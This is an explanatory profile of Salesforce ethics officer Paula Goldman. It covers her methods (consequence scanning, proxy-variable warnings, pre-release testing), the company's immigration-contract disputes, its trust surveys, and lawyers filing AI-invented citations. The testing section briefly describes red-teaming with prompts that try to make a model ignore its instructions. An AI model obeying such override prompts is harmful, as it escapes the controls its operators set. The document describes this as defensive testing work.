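# Paula Goldman on building ethics into business software: her interviews, talks and writing

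## Goldman's role at Salesforce and her case for it

Paula Goldman is the Chief Ethical and Humane Use Officer of Salesforce, a San Francisco software company. She became the first person to hold the post in January 2019 and is now also an executive vice president of product. Her job is to look for ways the company's products could do harm, press for changes while engineers are still building them, and help write the rules on how customers may use them. In interviews, talks, articles and a book, *Manage the Machine* (2026), she argues that companies should settle ethical questions during design, and that distrust limits what they gain from AI. Most accounts of her methods come from Goldman or her employer.

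Salesforce sells enterprise technology, which is software that organisations buy and use on their own customers and staff. In a 2021 podcast for MIT Sloan Management Review, Goldman described its products as sales, service and marketing tools that help companies and nonprofits understand the people they deal with. Some use AI, for example in chatbots that answer customers' questions and in scores that salespeople use to decide which prospect to pursue first.

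A social network runs its own service and can change what happens there. Selling business software is ethically more awkward because the supplier provides a general tool and the customer decides whose data goes in and what to do with the results. The same recruiting software can help a hospital hire nurses or a border agency hire officers, and it works properly in both cases. According to Stanford HAI's summary of a 2020 seminar, *Inescapable Logics and Unresolvable Tensions* (2020), Emanuel Moss, an anthropologist who has studied ethics staff in technology companies, made the general point that many of the most stubborn social harms come from products "that work exactly as intended".

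Goldman's job therefore covers both how products are designed and how they are used. The main tool for guiding use is the guardrail, a rule or technical limit on what a product or its users can do.

### Career before Salesforce

Goldman has a doctorate in anthropology from Harvard, where she wrote her dissertation on how unorthodox ideas become mainstream. In a January 2023 interview with Salesforce, she connected that research to her current work, saying that dealing with the risks of technology means changing norms in a company, an industry and society, as well as working with product teams. She managed a low-cost private school in rural India and a group of very small businesses in post-war Bosnia before joining Omidyar Network, the investment firm of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. There she led the firm's work on impact investing (investing for social benefit as well as profit) and later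 its Tech and Society Solutions Lab.

In 2018 Omidyar Network and the Institute for the Future, a forecasting nonprofit, released the Ethical Operating System, or Ethical OS, a guide for people who make technology. It opens with fourteen scenarios to get a team talking about the long-term effects of new products. The second part is a checklist, and the third offers seven strategies for acting on what the team has found.

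The checklist has 21 questions in eight "risk zones", including propaganda, addiction, algorithmic bias and state surveillance. HKS Spotlight's *Ethical OS Toolkit* explains why a team should go through all 21, even those that look irrelevant. For example, a drone maker has probably thought about privacy and weapons, but perhaps not about what an authoritarian government could do once drones are everywhere. One of the strategies, borrowed from computer security, is for companies to pay "bounties" to outsiders who spot social risks, as they now pay hackers who report security flaws.

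In Omidyar Network's launch announcement for the toolkit, Goldman said that technology companies should take steps to design products responsibly before bringing them to market. She said the toolkit was inspired by industry standards for security risk and would help developers think about "long-term societal impact". Nearly 20 companies, schools and startups were piloting it at the time, including Mozilla. HKS Spotlight later reported that more than 200 companies had been trained in the checklist and over 10,000 people had been trained through an online course, but these figures don't measure whether anyone changed a product.

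### The 2018 protests and the new office

In March 2018 Salesforce took on US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) as a customer, supplying tools for recruiting and communications. That summer, as the US government separated immigrant families at the Mexican border, more than 650 employees signed a letter asking the company to reconsider the contract. Marc Benioff, the chief executive, refused. He called the separations immoral but argued that Salesforce's software played no part in them, according to Fortune's *Marc Benioff Is ‘Proud’ of Salesforce Employees Protesting Contracts With Border Authorities* (2018). The company pledged $1 million to help affected families.

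Benioff and the employees who signed disagreed about how far a supplier's responsibility extends. He drew the line at software being used to carry out the policy itself, while the employees objected to any business with the agency.

Salesforce set up its Office of Ethical and Humane Use the same year. In December it announced Goldman's appointment. She would start on January 7, 2019 and report to Tony Prophet, the chief equality officer (Salesforce, 2018). Prophet had met with some of the protesting staff in June. Goldman had already served on the office's advisory council.

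The timing makes the border contract a likely cause of Goldman's appointment, although neither the 2018 announcement nor her own later account mentions it. A Business Insider report, republished as Pulse's *Salesforce is hiring its first Chief Ethical and Humane Use officer*, noted that the appointment came during a year when technology workers protested over military and immigration deals. Goldman's account, in CXOTalk's *Salesforce’s Chief Ethical and Humane Use Officer* (2026), is more general. She says that leaders and employees were asking questions about advanced technology, especially AI, and that the company created an office and told her to work out the answers.

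By January 2023 the office had three lines of work. The largest was what Goldman calls ethics by design: looking for possible harms and building in safeguards while a team is making a product, instead of after release. A policy team looked at how customers use the products. Another team worked on accessibility for disabled people and on inclusive design, which means designing with and for people whom standard designs tend to exclude. An advisory board of academics, civil society representatives, executives and frontline employees discussed which areas Salesforce should enter or avoid, though Goldman did not describe it as having a vote on contracts. She said that the company would still get things wrong, and hoped that such discussions would help it change course faster.

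### Her arguments for such an office

Goldman's favourite argument is a comparison between AI ethics and computer security. She said in the 2021 podcast that someone watching viruses spread in the 1990s might have wondered how anyone could predict every risk. Security has since become a mature discipline, and most companies have teams and protocols for it. She thinks AI ethics is at an early stage of the same development. She had made the comparison a year earlier to the journalist Linda Kinstler, using the 1980s instead, and Salesforce's *On Ethics and Ethicists in Today's Tech Arena* (2020) reproduces her remarks. She told Kinstler that no one would now ship a major product without red-teaming it (attacking it on purpose to find its weaknesses) or checking its security safeguards.

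The comparison is a good answer to the complaint that ethical harms are too varied to plan for, since people could have said the same about viruses. I put less weight on it as a forecast, for two reasons.

The comparison with security is weaker as a forecast. A security team usually knows what failure looks like, because someone has gained unauthorized access. In ethics, people often disagree about whether a failure has happened. Goldman acknowledged this when she told Kinstler that very few of these issues have a clear answer, and that much depends on "which values are you holding up highest". Supplier and customer also share an interest in keeping attackers out, but a contested use of business software may be exactly what the customer is paying for.

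Her second argument is that ethics work belongs in a company's core business. *Paula Goldman*, a page of her answers as a member of MIT Sloan Management Review's panel on responsible AI, records that she disagreed with tying such work to corporate social responsibility, the part of a business that typically handles its charitable and social programmes. She called alignment with those programmes helpful, but said that technology ethics "drives at business fundamentals" and that her team sits at the heart of product strategy. Her own position has also moved towards product, at least on paper. She started under the chief equality officer and now holds a senior product title.

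If an ethics team justifies its existence by serving the business, its case is strongest when the ethical choice is also profitable. The team needs some other source of authority when that choice loses a sale.

Goldman neither agreed nor disagreed that one department should run responsible AI. She considers it necessary that engineering, security, product and legal staff each handle part of it, but she also wants an oversight function with a view across all of them, because it doesn't help if they work independently. Elsewhere on the panel she said that responsible AI works only once everyone in the organisation owns it, and in the podcast she warned against ethics becoming "some effort off in a corner". On this view, her office coordinates and supplies methods, such as consequence scanning (a structured team discussion of a product's possible effects), while the product teams do much of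 the work.

### Her view of regulation

Goldman has said that governments and civil society groups must play a part in this alongside companies. When the podcast hosts asked in 2021 how the field would look in ten years, she pointed to the European Union's draft AI law and to debates over privacy and social media. She said of technology companies' own efforts, "I actually don't think it would scale on its own."

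In January 2023, while serving on a committee that advised the US government on AI, Goldman welcomed both the discussion of a national privacy bill and the European work on AI. Many details were still undecided, but she liked the prospect of guardrails that everyone could follow because they would make it much easier to act responsibly.

By 2026 Goldman was talking more about what rules should leave to companies and individuals. A CXOTalk viewer asked whether there would be a hodgepodge if every organisation wrote its own AI ethics. Goldman replied that many rules already apply, such as discrimination laws, which bind companies whether or not they use AI. Newer rules require companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. She thought society should set basic guardrails like these and let companies and individuals experiment within them. She said Salesforce's part is to ship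 technology that is trustworthy and doesn't break the law, and customers can "paint within those lines".

Her emphasis changed more than her views did, since she wanted shared rules in all three years. In 2021 she said outside pressure would make company ethics spread, and in 2026 she presented law as a floor with plenty of room above it. Both versions suit a software supplier fairly well. A floor binds competitors too, which matters because a company can put itself at a disadvantage by following rules that don't yet exist, as one executive told Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) in *Owning Ethics*. Room above the floor suits customers who want to make their own choices. But a floor doesn't help with disputes like the one over the border contract, where a use is lawful but many people, including the supplier's own staff, think it is wrong.

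### How much power in-house ethicists have

Kinstler's article for the technology site Protocol, *Ethicists were hired to save tech’s soul. Will anyone let them?* (2020), raised doubts about jobs like Goldman's. A summary by the publisher getAbstract says firms were adding ethical thinking to their processes, "but ethical outcomes are optional". Kinstler interviewed Don Heider, who ran an ethics centre that makes tools for engineers. In a passage republished by the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, he said ordinary employees were more open to the work than top executives.

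Researchers who interviewed people in these jobs found much the same thing. Metcalf and his co-authors spoke to 17 people who either held such a role or had made ethics their personal mission, and called them "ethics owners", in the corporate sense of owning a project. One worked for a large enterprise software company and had turned the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into a practical guide for screening out problematic clients. But the interviewees also described pressure to choose measures that would not hurt the bottom line. One said that ethics "never makes you money" but can save a lot of it. *The Ethical Dilemma at the Heart of Big Tech Companies* (Harvard Business Review, 2019), which draws on the same research, concludes that pressure to fit in reduces an ethics owner's capacity to object to a questionable product.

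Later studies are also discouraging. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) draws on 25 interviews, 21 of them with people whose work focused on responsible AI. These workers struggled to get attention when a product launch was near, and they could seldom express their results in the metrics companies use to reward staff. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on. The sample is small, and many of the more than 150 people the researchers contacted declined, some because of confidentiality agreements. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) attributes the problem to ownership. Ethics teams don't own products that bring in revenue, so they often lack real authority over product decisions. The measures that succeed tend to be narrow ones that please regulators or customers or prevent a public relations crisis.

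Goldman's answer to Kinstler was mostly about how ethics work would develop over time. She said that the industry was at an inflection point, and that ethics needed both tools and norms, meaning a shared belief that the work matters. She called how to spread those norms "the billion-dollar question". Her answer is a reasonable account of how a profession grows, but it doesn't address who wins when an ethics officer and a sales team disagree today.

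Some of the research may apply less well to Goldman. Most people in the 2023 study were in their late twenties to mid-forties, with titles such as researcher, engineer or program manager, while Goldman is a senior executive with a product title. Her seniority should help, but it is hard for an outsider to judge how much because, as Metcalf and colleagues point out, companies rarely talk about the products they chose not to launch.

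### Immigration contracts since 2025

The 2018 dispute has returned, this time involving AI directly. In October 2025 the *New York Times* reported that Salesforce had pitched its AI tools to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations, as a way to hire 10,000 new officers and agents quickly. KTVU's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff faces new controversy over ICE* reports that the company did not dispute that the documents were genuine but said it could not comment on them. Recruiting was also one of the purposes of the 2018 border contract.

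In February 2026 Benioff joked at a company event in Las Vegas that ICE agents were in the building watching the international employees. More than 1,400 employees then signed a letter about ICE. HR Brew's *Salesforce employees respond to CEO Marc Benioff’s insensitive ICE comment* (2026) quotes the letter's objections to the hiring pitch and to a proposal to use AI to vet reports from the agency's tip line. According to Semafor's *Corporate leaders face employee pushback over ICE ties* (2026), the employees demanded that Salesforce cancel all potential business with ICE.

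It is unclear how much business with ICE Salesforce could cancel. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, is a well-established Salesforce customer, according to TechTarget's *Salesforce layoffs continue as high-ranking executives leave*. Outside campaigners refer to existing ICE contracts, and more than 630 people and Buddhist congregations signed an open letter asking Benioff to end them, according to Madrid-Lilly's *The Buddhist Community Calling Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff to Action* (2026). On September 15, 2026, the publication date of Goldman's book, about 100 people protested outside Dreamforce, the company's annual conference, with the same demand among others. Gazetteer SF's *Dreamforce protestors demand Marc Benioff ‘support democracy’* (2026) reported that day that it was still unclear whether Salesforce had dropped its potential business with the agency.

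Goldman appears to have made no public comment on the ICE pitch, the letters or the protests, so the public cannot tell whether her office reviewed the pitch or what would have happened if it had advised against it. Her silence doesn't show that she approved, since an executive who objects to a sale will normally do so in private.

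## How she says ethics enters product development

Most of the work Goldman describes happens before a product exists, starting when a team is still deciding what to build. Disputes like the one over ICE come later and are about who may use existing products.

### Consequence scanning

At that point a team can hold a consequence scanning session to discuss the product's possible effects. Samantha Brown created the method at Doteveryone, a British think tank, according to Safety Tech Network's *Consequence Scanning*. Brown (2019) introduced it in *Agile Approach to Designing for Consequences* as a new event for Agile teams, which build software in short cycles and often keep a backlog, a running list of work to do.

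Doteveryone's *Consequence Scanning* recommends holding a session when a team first conceives a product, again when it plans the roadmap, and again when it creates features. The team lists the effects it intends and any others that might follow. It then picks the good effects to focus on and the bad ones to prevent or reduce. mySociety, a British nonprofit that adopted the method, warns that intended consequences aren't always positive.

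*Plan a Consequence Scanning Workshop*, part of Salesforce's free online training, describes the company's own version. Participants bring a list of intended effects, and a facilitator places these on a four-box grid that separates intended from unintended effects and positive effects from those the team should mitigate. Participants then use prompts to think beyond the obvious user. For instance, an app on which strangers lend each other things might also help criminals launder money. One question in Salesforce's *Incorporate Ethics by Design Concepts* is what would happen to communities if everyone in the world were doing this. That guide suggests that even 45 to 90 minutes is worthwhile.

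The group then sorts the effects by how much it can do about them. It can act on some directly, for example by providing technical support that makes a product more accessible. It can only influence others, and some, like the political climate, it can only monitor. Participants vote on which effects need attention, product managers take charge of the next steps, and at a later meeting the fixes become engineering tasks or roadmap changes. Goldman told the MIT Sloan Management Review podcast in 2021 that ideas from these sessions "actually go on the backlog for that team", and that this is how to influence what a team builds.

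The backlog is the most practical part of the method because it turns a worry raised in a meeting into a job with an owner. But a fix in the backlog has to compete with features that customers are asking for. Salesforce's example of an effect that a team can only influence is a feature that might harm communities. In that case, staff take their concerns to the company's leaders. So staff in the workshop can question whether to build something, but executives decide. Salesforce also advises teams to examine one feature at a time. That probably improves the discussion, but it also makes it unlikely that anyone will get to a question like whether to sell to ICE.

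Goldman said in the podcast that consequence scanning is "not foolproof, for sure," and that a team won't predict everything. She thought the work was getting better as companies saw consequences at scale and heard criticism from society. If she is right, some of the improvement comes from harm that earlier products have already done.

### Defaults and the postcode warning

Customers make many decisions after Salesforce's engineers have finished. Goldman tries to influence those decisions with default settings and prompts that appear while they are working.

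In her January 2023 interview with Salesforce, she gave the example of Data Cloud, which combines a company's customer data in real time. Her team had spent two years working with the product's developers on privacy and data ethics. The software encourages marketers to divide their audiences by behaviour and interest instead of gender or race. A sports shop, for instance, might send a running-shoe offer to people who recently bought running gear instead of to young men, which would probably also sell more shoes.

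Leaving race out of a campaign doesn't always remove its influence, because a correlated data field, such as ZIP code, can stand in for it as a proxy variable. In the podcast, Goldman described a prompt in the software that appears when a user leaves race out of an AI model but includes a ZIP code field, which "can be highly correlated with race". Salesforce (2023) also lists this kind of warning among the ways it guides customers.

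An invented example shows how large the effect can be. A company has 1,000 customers in two postcodes, 500 from each of two racial groups.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Postcode A | 400 | 100 |
| Postcode B | 100 | 400 |
| Share reached by a campaign sent only to A | 80% | 20% |

Race appears nowhere in the campaign's settings, but a customer in the first group is four times as likely to get the offer.

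A warning helps a marketer who hadn't noticed this, but they still have to decide whether the gap matters. If the offer is for a Saturday event at a shop in postcode A, writing to people who live nearby is reasonable. If it is for a job or a loan, most of the second group never hears about it. The percentages are the same in both cases, so the marketer can't distinguish them from the data alone. The warning also won't stop a marketer who wants to leave out the second group, and may show them which field to use.

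Deleting the postcode field may not be enough either. Suppose the marketer instead targets past customers of the shop in postcode A, and that 60% of A's residents and 10% of B's have bought something there, whatever their race. The offer now reaches 250 people, or 50%, of the first group (240 from A and 10 from B) and 100 people, or 20%, of the second (60 from A and 40 from B). The marketer has segmented by behaviour, as Goldman recommends, and a large gap remains. The company would need data on its customers' race to find the gap, and it may have deliberately avoided collecting that data.

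Goldman said in the podcast that software has to do part of the work because of the scale involved, alongside human judgment and a good process. She does not claim that prompts alone solve the problem.

### The Valoir figures

Goldman also argues that ethical handling of data saves money. In the January 2023 interview she cited a study by Valoir, a technology analyst firm, which she said had found that ethical data practices can free up 10% of marketers' time and 40 to 50 hours of engineering time "every couple weeks". Such practices can also help companies keep more first-party data, the information they collect directly from their customers.

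Salesforce commissioned the research from Valoir, and Salesforce's *New Research Reveals 4 Ways Businesses Can Maximize Trust & Savings* (2022) presents the figures differently. Valoir used survey responses and interviews with executives and specialists to estimate that marketers spend 8 to 12% of their productive time on inefficient data management. A company would save that much time only if better practices eliminated all the waste. Valoir also estimated that complex ethical and privacy requirements would soon take up to 10% of developers' time. A company might save the 40 to 50 hours by outsourcing data management to a provider "like Salesforce", but the article doesn't give a period for that saving.

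The time saved also depends on how many developers a company has. Ten percent of a full-time developer's work is eight hours a fortnight, so even if the provider took over all of this work, a company would need five or six developers to save 40 to 50 hours in that time. A company with two developers could save 16 hours at most.

Surveys and estimates can't show that ethical practices caused a saving, because that would take a comparison with similar companies that didn't adopt them. Rebecca Wettemann, who wrote the study, blamed the wasted time on companies not having "the right software in place", so the figures support buying data management software more directly than they support ethics by design.

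### Testing before release

Before a product ships, Goldman's office reviews it and tries to make it fail. Salesforce described the process in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a voluntary disclosure to the OECD. Product managers from the office find out what the product is for, how it works and who will use it. They list the ways it could do harm and assess each risk with and without safeguards.

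Salesforce also measures its AI models for bias, privacy and robustness, and uses low scores to decide what to investigate further. A toxicity score, for instance, doesn't show what kind of toxic text a model produces or how easily a user can get the model to produce it.

In an interview for *From Code to Conscience*, an article on a site about Salesforce software, Goldman said that her team does adversarial testing, also called red-teaming, on products that could have a bigger effect on people's lives. People write the first attacks, including prompts that try to make a model ignore its instructions. Software then generates random variations on the attacks that worked, so the company can run many more. Salesforce has also hired an outside firm to attack Agentforce for Developers, one of its AI products. In Salesforce's account of that exercise, Sarah Tan, a director of responsible AI, said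 that relying on only insiders or only outsiders can leave blind spots.

"Trust testing" is meant to find subtler problems. Employees around the world invent detailed personas and use the AI as those people might, watching for biased or inconsistent answers. Goldman said her office works with employee groups to get a variety of perspectives. On CXOTalk in 2026, she described checking whether a product still gives the right results to someone with a different accent or an "off-the-wall perspective". Salesforce's platform also lets customers test about 20 versions of the same question to see whether the answers follow the same rules.

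The mix of testers matters because a voice system might work perfectly for everyone on the team that built it but misunderstand people with other accents. Having employees play personas may not be enough, since a software company employee playing a pensioner who is applying for benefits may miss what would confuse a real one.

By September 2024 Salesforce had run 19 internal and 2 external exercises of this kind on its generative AI. It reported that testing before launch had cut toxic, biased or unsafe outputs by 35% in one marketing feature, and that work with a partner company had cut biased outputs from 69% to 4%.

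These are the most useful figures Salesforce has published on its testing because they measure what the products do, but Salesforce chose which results to publish. The 35% cut is also hard to interpret without a starting point, since it could be a fall from 20% to 13% or from 2% to 1.3%. Salesforce gives a starting point for the other result, but not the number of outputs tested, the definition of bias or the kind of prompts used. The kind of prompts matters because hostile ones can produce a high failure rate in a product that rarely fails with ordinary customers.

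*From Code to Conscience* raises a different objection, that these measures address how well the technology works and not its wider effects on society, such as the loss of entry-level jobs. An AI customer service system could pass every test and still put people out of work. Consequence scanning does allow for this concern, because "Displacement and Societal Shifts" is one of the six kinds of unintended consequence in Salesforce's training material. A product team that wrote it down would then have to decide whether it could act, and it probably couldn't do much about a customer's staffing plans.

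### Accessibility and inclusive design

In the January 2023 interview, Goldman described accessibility as both a matter of equality and a source of innovation. The equality argument is particularly strong for enterprise technology, because employees rarely choose the software they use at work. If a screen reader can't read the company's sales software, a blind salesperson may not be able to do the job.

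She gave no example of an innovation that came from accessibility work, but the idea is plausible because designing for people with a particular need often helps others too. Captions, for example, help both deaf viewers and people watching television in a noisy room.

In her written answers for the MIT Sloan Management Review panel, Goldman also argued that building ethics and inclusion into AI makes it more accurate as well as less biased. She mentioned facial recognition that misidentifies people of colour and recruiting tools that favour men. Facial recognition supports her point well, because a system that stops misidentifying people of colour becomes both fairer and more accurate. The recruiting example is less clear, because a tool trained on a company's past hiring could predict the company's decisions very accurately and still favour men if the company did.

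*Trust in the Era of Agents*, Salesforce's 2026 summary of its second annual report on trusted AI, describes accessibility work that includes usability studies with disabled people, automated checks and a tool that helps developers write more accessible code. The company has also committed to meeting WCAG 2.2 AA, the middle of three levels in the international guidelines for accessible web content. Outsiders can use published criteria to check whether the company has met this commitment, which they can't do for most of Goldman's other aims.

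Goldman argued more broadly for inclusive design in a Dreamforce interview about customer trust. Salesforce's *Dreamforce Special* summarises her view that the people an organisation builds an AI tool for "need a seat at the table" during its design. She also called transparency the key to trust, and said organisations should tell customers when they are dealing with AI, what to expect from it and how the organisation will use their data.

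On CXOTalk, Goldman argued that employees should help decide how AI changes their work. She described a car factory that was training workers to deal with robots. The factory had deliberately chosen instructors who had worked on the shop floor, and these instructors built apps around the failures they had seen there.

Including the intended users doesn't necessarily account for everyone a product affects. When a hospital buys recruiting software, a manager uses it, but it also affects a nurse applying for a job. The nurse may never see the software and may have different interests from the manager. In *Speculation for RE*, Darby, Sawyer and Bencomo propose a planning method that has development teams consider people who don't use a product as well as those who do. Consequence scanning can do the same if someone in the workshop thinks of the nurse, but having the nurse there would be a stronger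 protection.

### Evidence that the methods reduce harm

Salesforce almost certainly does much of what Goldman describes. It has published its workshop instructions, and it reported that in its 2026 financial year it reviewed more than 370 internal uses of AI and more than 240 customer-facing AI capabilities before deployment. Those numbers suggest that review has become routine, but they don't show how many reviews changed or stopped a product.

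Ethics by design should sometimes lead a company not to build something, and facial recognition is a clear example at Salesforce. The company's *Trusted AI and Agents Impact Report* (2025), which Goldman co-introduced, describes how Salesforce weighed the technology's risks in 2017, including inaccuracy, bias and loss of privacy, and decided not to develop it. But Salesforce made that decision a year before it set up the ethics office and more than a year before Goldman joined, so it can't be credited to her methods.

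There is little independent research on consequence scanning. In a thesis on how software teams anticipate problems, Rigotti associates the approach with a more risk-averse mindset and found that practitioners were interested in it, though their interest doesn't show that it works. Darby and colleagues evaluated a comparable method of their own in three workshops. It helped participants consider a technology's effects from more points of view, but the researchers describe it as "not predictive" and its practical form as preliminary.

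The same gap exists across the field. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) examined 37 publications that discuss evaluations of 27 tools, including five workshop guides. Most of the evaluations looked at whether people could use the tool, typically through small qualitative studies in a lab. They paid much less attention to whether the tool changed how people developed AI. A team could find a workshop easy to run, fill in the grid and still ship the same product. The researchers picked the tools for variety and used only public documents, so companies may have better evidence that they haven't released.

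Berman and colleagues suggest learning from education, where researchers compare students who get a new kind of teaching with similar students who don't. Salesforce is big enough that it could introduce consequence scanning to some product teams a year before others, then compare how many fixes for possible harms each group shipped and how many problems customers reported afterwards. The comparison would be messy, because teams talk to each other and a team that has learned to look for harm may report more of it. It would still be much better evidence than a count of reviews.

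## Her argument that distrust holds back AI

Goldman treats distrust of AI as a business problem as well as an ethical one. She argues that a company gains from AI only if its staff and customers use it. They hold back when they doubt that a product is accurate or fair, or that it protects their data, even if it passed every test before release. Safeguards that address those doubts should therefore increase use and profits.

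She gave an example of the gains at Fortune's Brainstorm AI conference in London in April 2024. A luxury brand gave its customer service staff one of Salesforce's first generative AI products. The staff spent less time looking up answers to routine questions and more time talking to customers, and Goldman said product conversions (enquiries that end in a sale) rose by 20%. If the staff had distrusted the product's answers and looked everything up anyway, the brand would not have seen these gains.

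People often have good reasons for their doubts. *The next AI winter could be caused by users' trust issues* (Rogelberg, 2024) cites an MIT Media Lab study of software that identifies people's race and gender. The software was wrong less than 1% of the time for light-skinned men and 35% of the time for dark-skinned women. A dark-skinned woman would be sensible to refuse to rely on it, and a better product would change her mind.

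Goldman's reasoning applies best to the businesses that buy from Salesforce. *Salesforce’s chief ethical and humane use officer says AI needs guardrails* (Hinchliffe and Abrams, 2024) reports that one of their top questions about AI is "Can we trust it?" A business can ask for evidence about security and accuracy before it signs a contract, so a supplier with poor answers may lose the sale. A shopper talking to a retailer's chatbot can't inspect that evidence.

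### The trust gap in Salesforce's surveys

The trust gap is the difference between the tasks AI products are offered for and the tasks customers or employees trust them to do. Salesforce's figures for it come mostly from its own surveys. Salesforce's *Businesses Adopting AI Risk a ‘Trust Gap’ with Customers* reports that in a survey from May to July 2023, 76% of customers trusted companies to make honest claims about their products and services, but only 57% trusted them to use AI ethically. Over the previous year, the share of consumers open to companies using AI to improve their experiences had fallen from 65% to 51%.

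These figures compare trust in two kinds of company behaviour. They don't show whether anyone avoided an AI product. A person who doubts that their bank uses AI ethically may still use its chatbot.

Goldman wrote the opening letter for the next edition, Salesforce's *State of the AI Connected Customer*, and pointed to a steep fall in trust.

| | 2023 survey | 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers | 11,000 | 15,015 |
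| Business buyers | 3,300 | 1,570 |
| Countries | 25 | 18 |
| Trust companies to use AI ethically | 57% | 42% |
| Say AI makes it more important for companies to be trustworthy | 68% | 61% |
| Feel that companies treat them as individuals | 39% | 73% |

I would not read too much into the size of that fall.

Business buyers made up 23% of the first sample and 9% of the second, and in 2023 they were 22 points more open to AI than consumers. If their trust differed by as much, and Salesforce didn't adjust for the change in mix, that change alone would explain about three points of the 15-point drop. The last row of the table is a stronger reason to doubt the comparison, because companies are unlikely to have become so much better at treating people as individuals in a single year. Something about the sample or the questions probably changed.

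Overall trust in companies also fell sharply in the 2024 survey. Salesforce suggests inflation and data breaches as partial causes, and AI safeguards would not affect inflation.

Salesforce also has an interest in the result, because it sells controls of the kind that its reports recommend. The distrust is real, since US opinion of AI was still largely negative in 2026, but a company can learn little from general polls about which safeguards would win people over. The 2024 survey is more useful for that. Transparency about how companies use AI ranked highest among the things that would increase trust, at 42%. Some 45% of consumers and 56% of business buyers said they would be more likely to use an AI agent (a system that plans and carries out a series of steps towards a goal) if there was a clear way to reach a person.

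Those answers support Goldman's claim that safeguards increase use, although people don't always do what they say in surveys. But the same customers' most common reasons for abandoning a brand in the past year were high prices, at 65%, and poor customer service, at 43%.

### The AI winter warning and mindful friction

In the London talk, Goldman said it was possible that "the next AI winter is caused by trust issues with AI" or by problems with adoption. An AI winter is a collapse in funding and interest, and earlier ones came after the technology fell short of its promoters' promises. This time, Goldman had no doubts about the technology but worried that people wouldn't accept it.

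Her remedy was mindful friction, deliberate checks that make a user stop and apply judgment. She brought it up when a lawyer in the audience asked how to ensure that people who talk about AI ethics also act on it. In one Salesforce marketing product, for example, AI can suggest the audience for an email campaign. If it suggests demographic groups, their boxes start unticked, and the marketer has to tick the ones to include. The postcode warning works in a similar way.

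She also described an audit trail that helps people notice problems across a whole system. If a company's AI generates a million emails and staff keep correcting the same 50 before sending them, the article the AI drew on for those 50 may be wrong. Nobody could find the error by reading all the emails, but a record of the edits would show where to look.

Both features could prevent mistakes, but their effect on public trust is less direct. The shop's customers benefit if the campaign is fairer, but they can't know that the software helped, because only the marketer sees the unticked box. A marketer in a hurry may also tick every box out of habit, and Goldman gave no figures on how often users change their minds.

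The AI winter had not arrived by late 2026. That April, a Fortune headline put Big Tech's AI spending for the year at nearly $700 billion. Use had also grown, even though many Americans disliked the technology. Goldman said only that a winter was possible, so this doesn't prove her wrong, but it does show that distrust and rapid growth can coexist for years.

Sabastian Niles, Salesforce's president and chief legal officer, put the company's case more strongly than she did. In Salesforce's *Why It's Critical to Build Trust in an AI World* (2024), he compared AI to the fastest and smartest car on the market and said that "if no one trusts it, no one will drive it". The same article reports that more than half of workers don't trust the data used to train AI. Yet a separate Salesforce analysis found many employees using AI tools their employers had not approved (55%) or had explicitly banned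 (40%). People evidently do use AI they have doubts about if it saves them enough time. Others have little choice, because their employer picks the software.

The evidence better fits a milder version of Goldman's argument, that distrust affects what people are willing to let AI do. In the 2024 survey, 40% of customers were comfortable with an AI agent scheduling appointments for them, and 17% with one making financial decisions. People's willingness also depends on their circumstances. Goldman told CXOTalk that people who have just learned they have a serious disease don't ask AI to schedule their first appointment, although the task is easy for it. At that moment they need empathy and a relationship with the people who will treat them.

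### Too much trust

In *From Code to Conscience*, Goldman said users need the right amount of trust, "not too little and not too much", to interpret what AI gives them. Her main example of too much trust is lawyers who file court documents citing cases that AI has invented. She took the first stories for a novelty and expected people to learn, but in 2026 she told CXOTalk that an online tracker had gone "well past 1,000" incidents.

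Her figure is correct, but by autumn it was well out of date. The tracker belongs to Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist. On October 12, 2026, it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill AI (2026). Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 in late December 2025, and it had reached 1,398 by early May. That is roughly five new cases a day throughout 2026.

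Charlotin mostly counts decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so mistakes that nobody noticed are missing. The tracker also can't be used to calculate an error rate, because no one knows how many filings involve AI. Of 50 entries dated from April 22 to May 6, 2026, 28 involved people representing themselves and 18 involved lawyers. People without a lawyer may trust AI too much, but they may also have no practical way to check it. Professionals have less excuse, yet in one Georgia case the tracker lists both a prosecutor and a judge, and the state's supreme court threw out the trial court's order.

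Simple arithmetic suggests why people don't just learn from experience how far to trust an AI tool. If a tool invents one citation in five at random, and a lawyer puts ten of its citations in each brief, about nine briefs in ten will contain a fake, and the lawyer will soon stop trusting the tool. If the tool improves and invents only one in a hundred, the lawyer could check 30 citations and still have a 74% chance of finding no fakes. It would be natural to stop checking then, but about one brief in ten would still contain a fake.

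This complicates some advice Goldman passed on from a friend, a partner at a large law firm. The friend treats AI like a junior employee, starting with limited work and expanding it as the results come in. That is a sensible way to find common mistakes, but it is much less likely to catch rare ones, and citing a single invented case in court can be enough for a fine.

Having the AI work from real documents should help, but it doesn't solve the problem either. Goldman recommends telling business AI which body of knowledge to stick to. Legal research tools already do something similar, and they still invented material at rates of 17% to 33%, according to a 2025 article cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). A lawyer who hears that a tool uses a real legal database could easily trust it too much.

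Goldman concludes that the tools remain useful but a person must answer for the result. She approves of companies that build in pauses, either before someone hands a problem to AI or after it makes a recommendation. Her team calls one version "human goes first". IKEA, for example, asked AI for a new kind of couch and kept getting ordinary couches. Its designers then came up with their own ideas, such as a campfire and a gathering place, and ended up with a couch weighing about ten pounds.

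All this makes the trust gap harder to interpret. If 42% of customers trust companies to use AI ethically, the right response depends on how many companies deserve that trust. A firm that raises the number through advertising, without behaving better, makes its customers easier to harm.

### Employees' trust and Salesforce's job cuts

Goldman wants companies to win over their employees as well. In 2024 she predicted that companies would pay more attention to bringing people along and letting them experiment. On CXOTalk in 2026, she said that employees "deserve a seat at the table" and that too often they see AI as "coming down from on high".

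Goldman says on her website that she wrote her book partly because people were acting as if AI would make humans irrelevant. She thinks human judgment matters more as AI improves, but calls keeping people at the centre "an intentional choice". An employer can choose otherwise, and Salesforce sells agents that do work people used to do.

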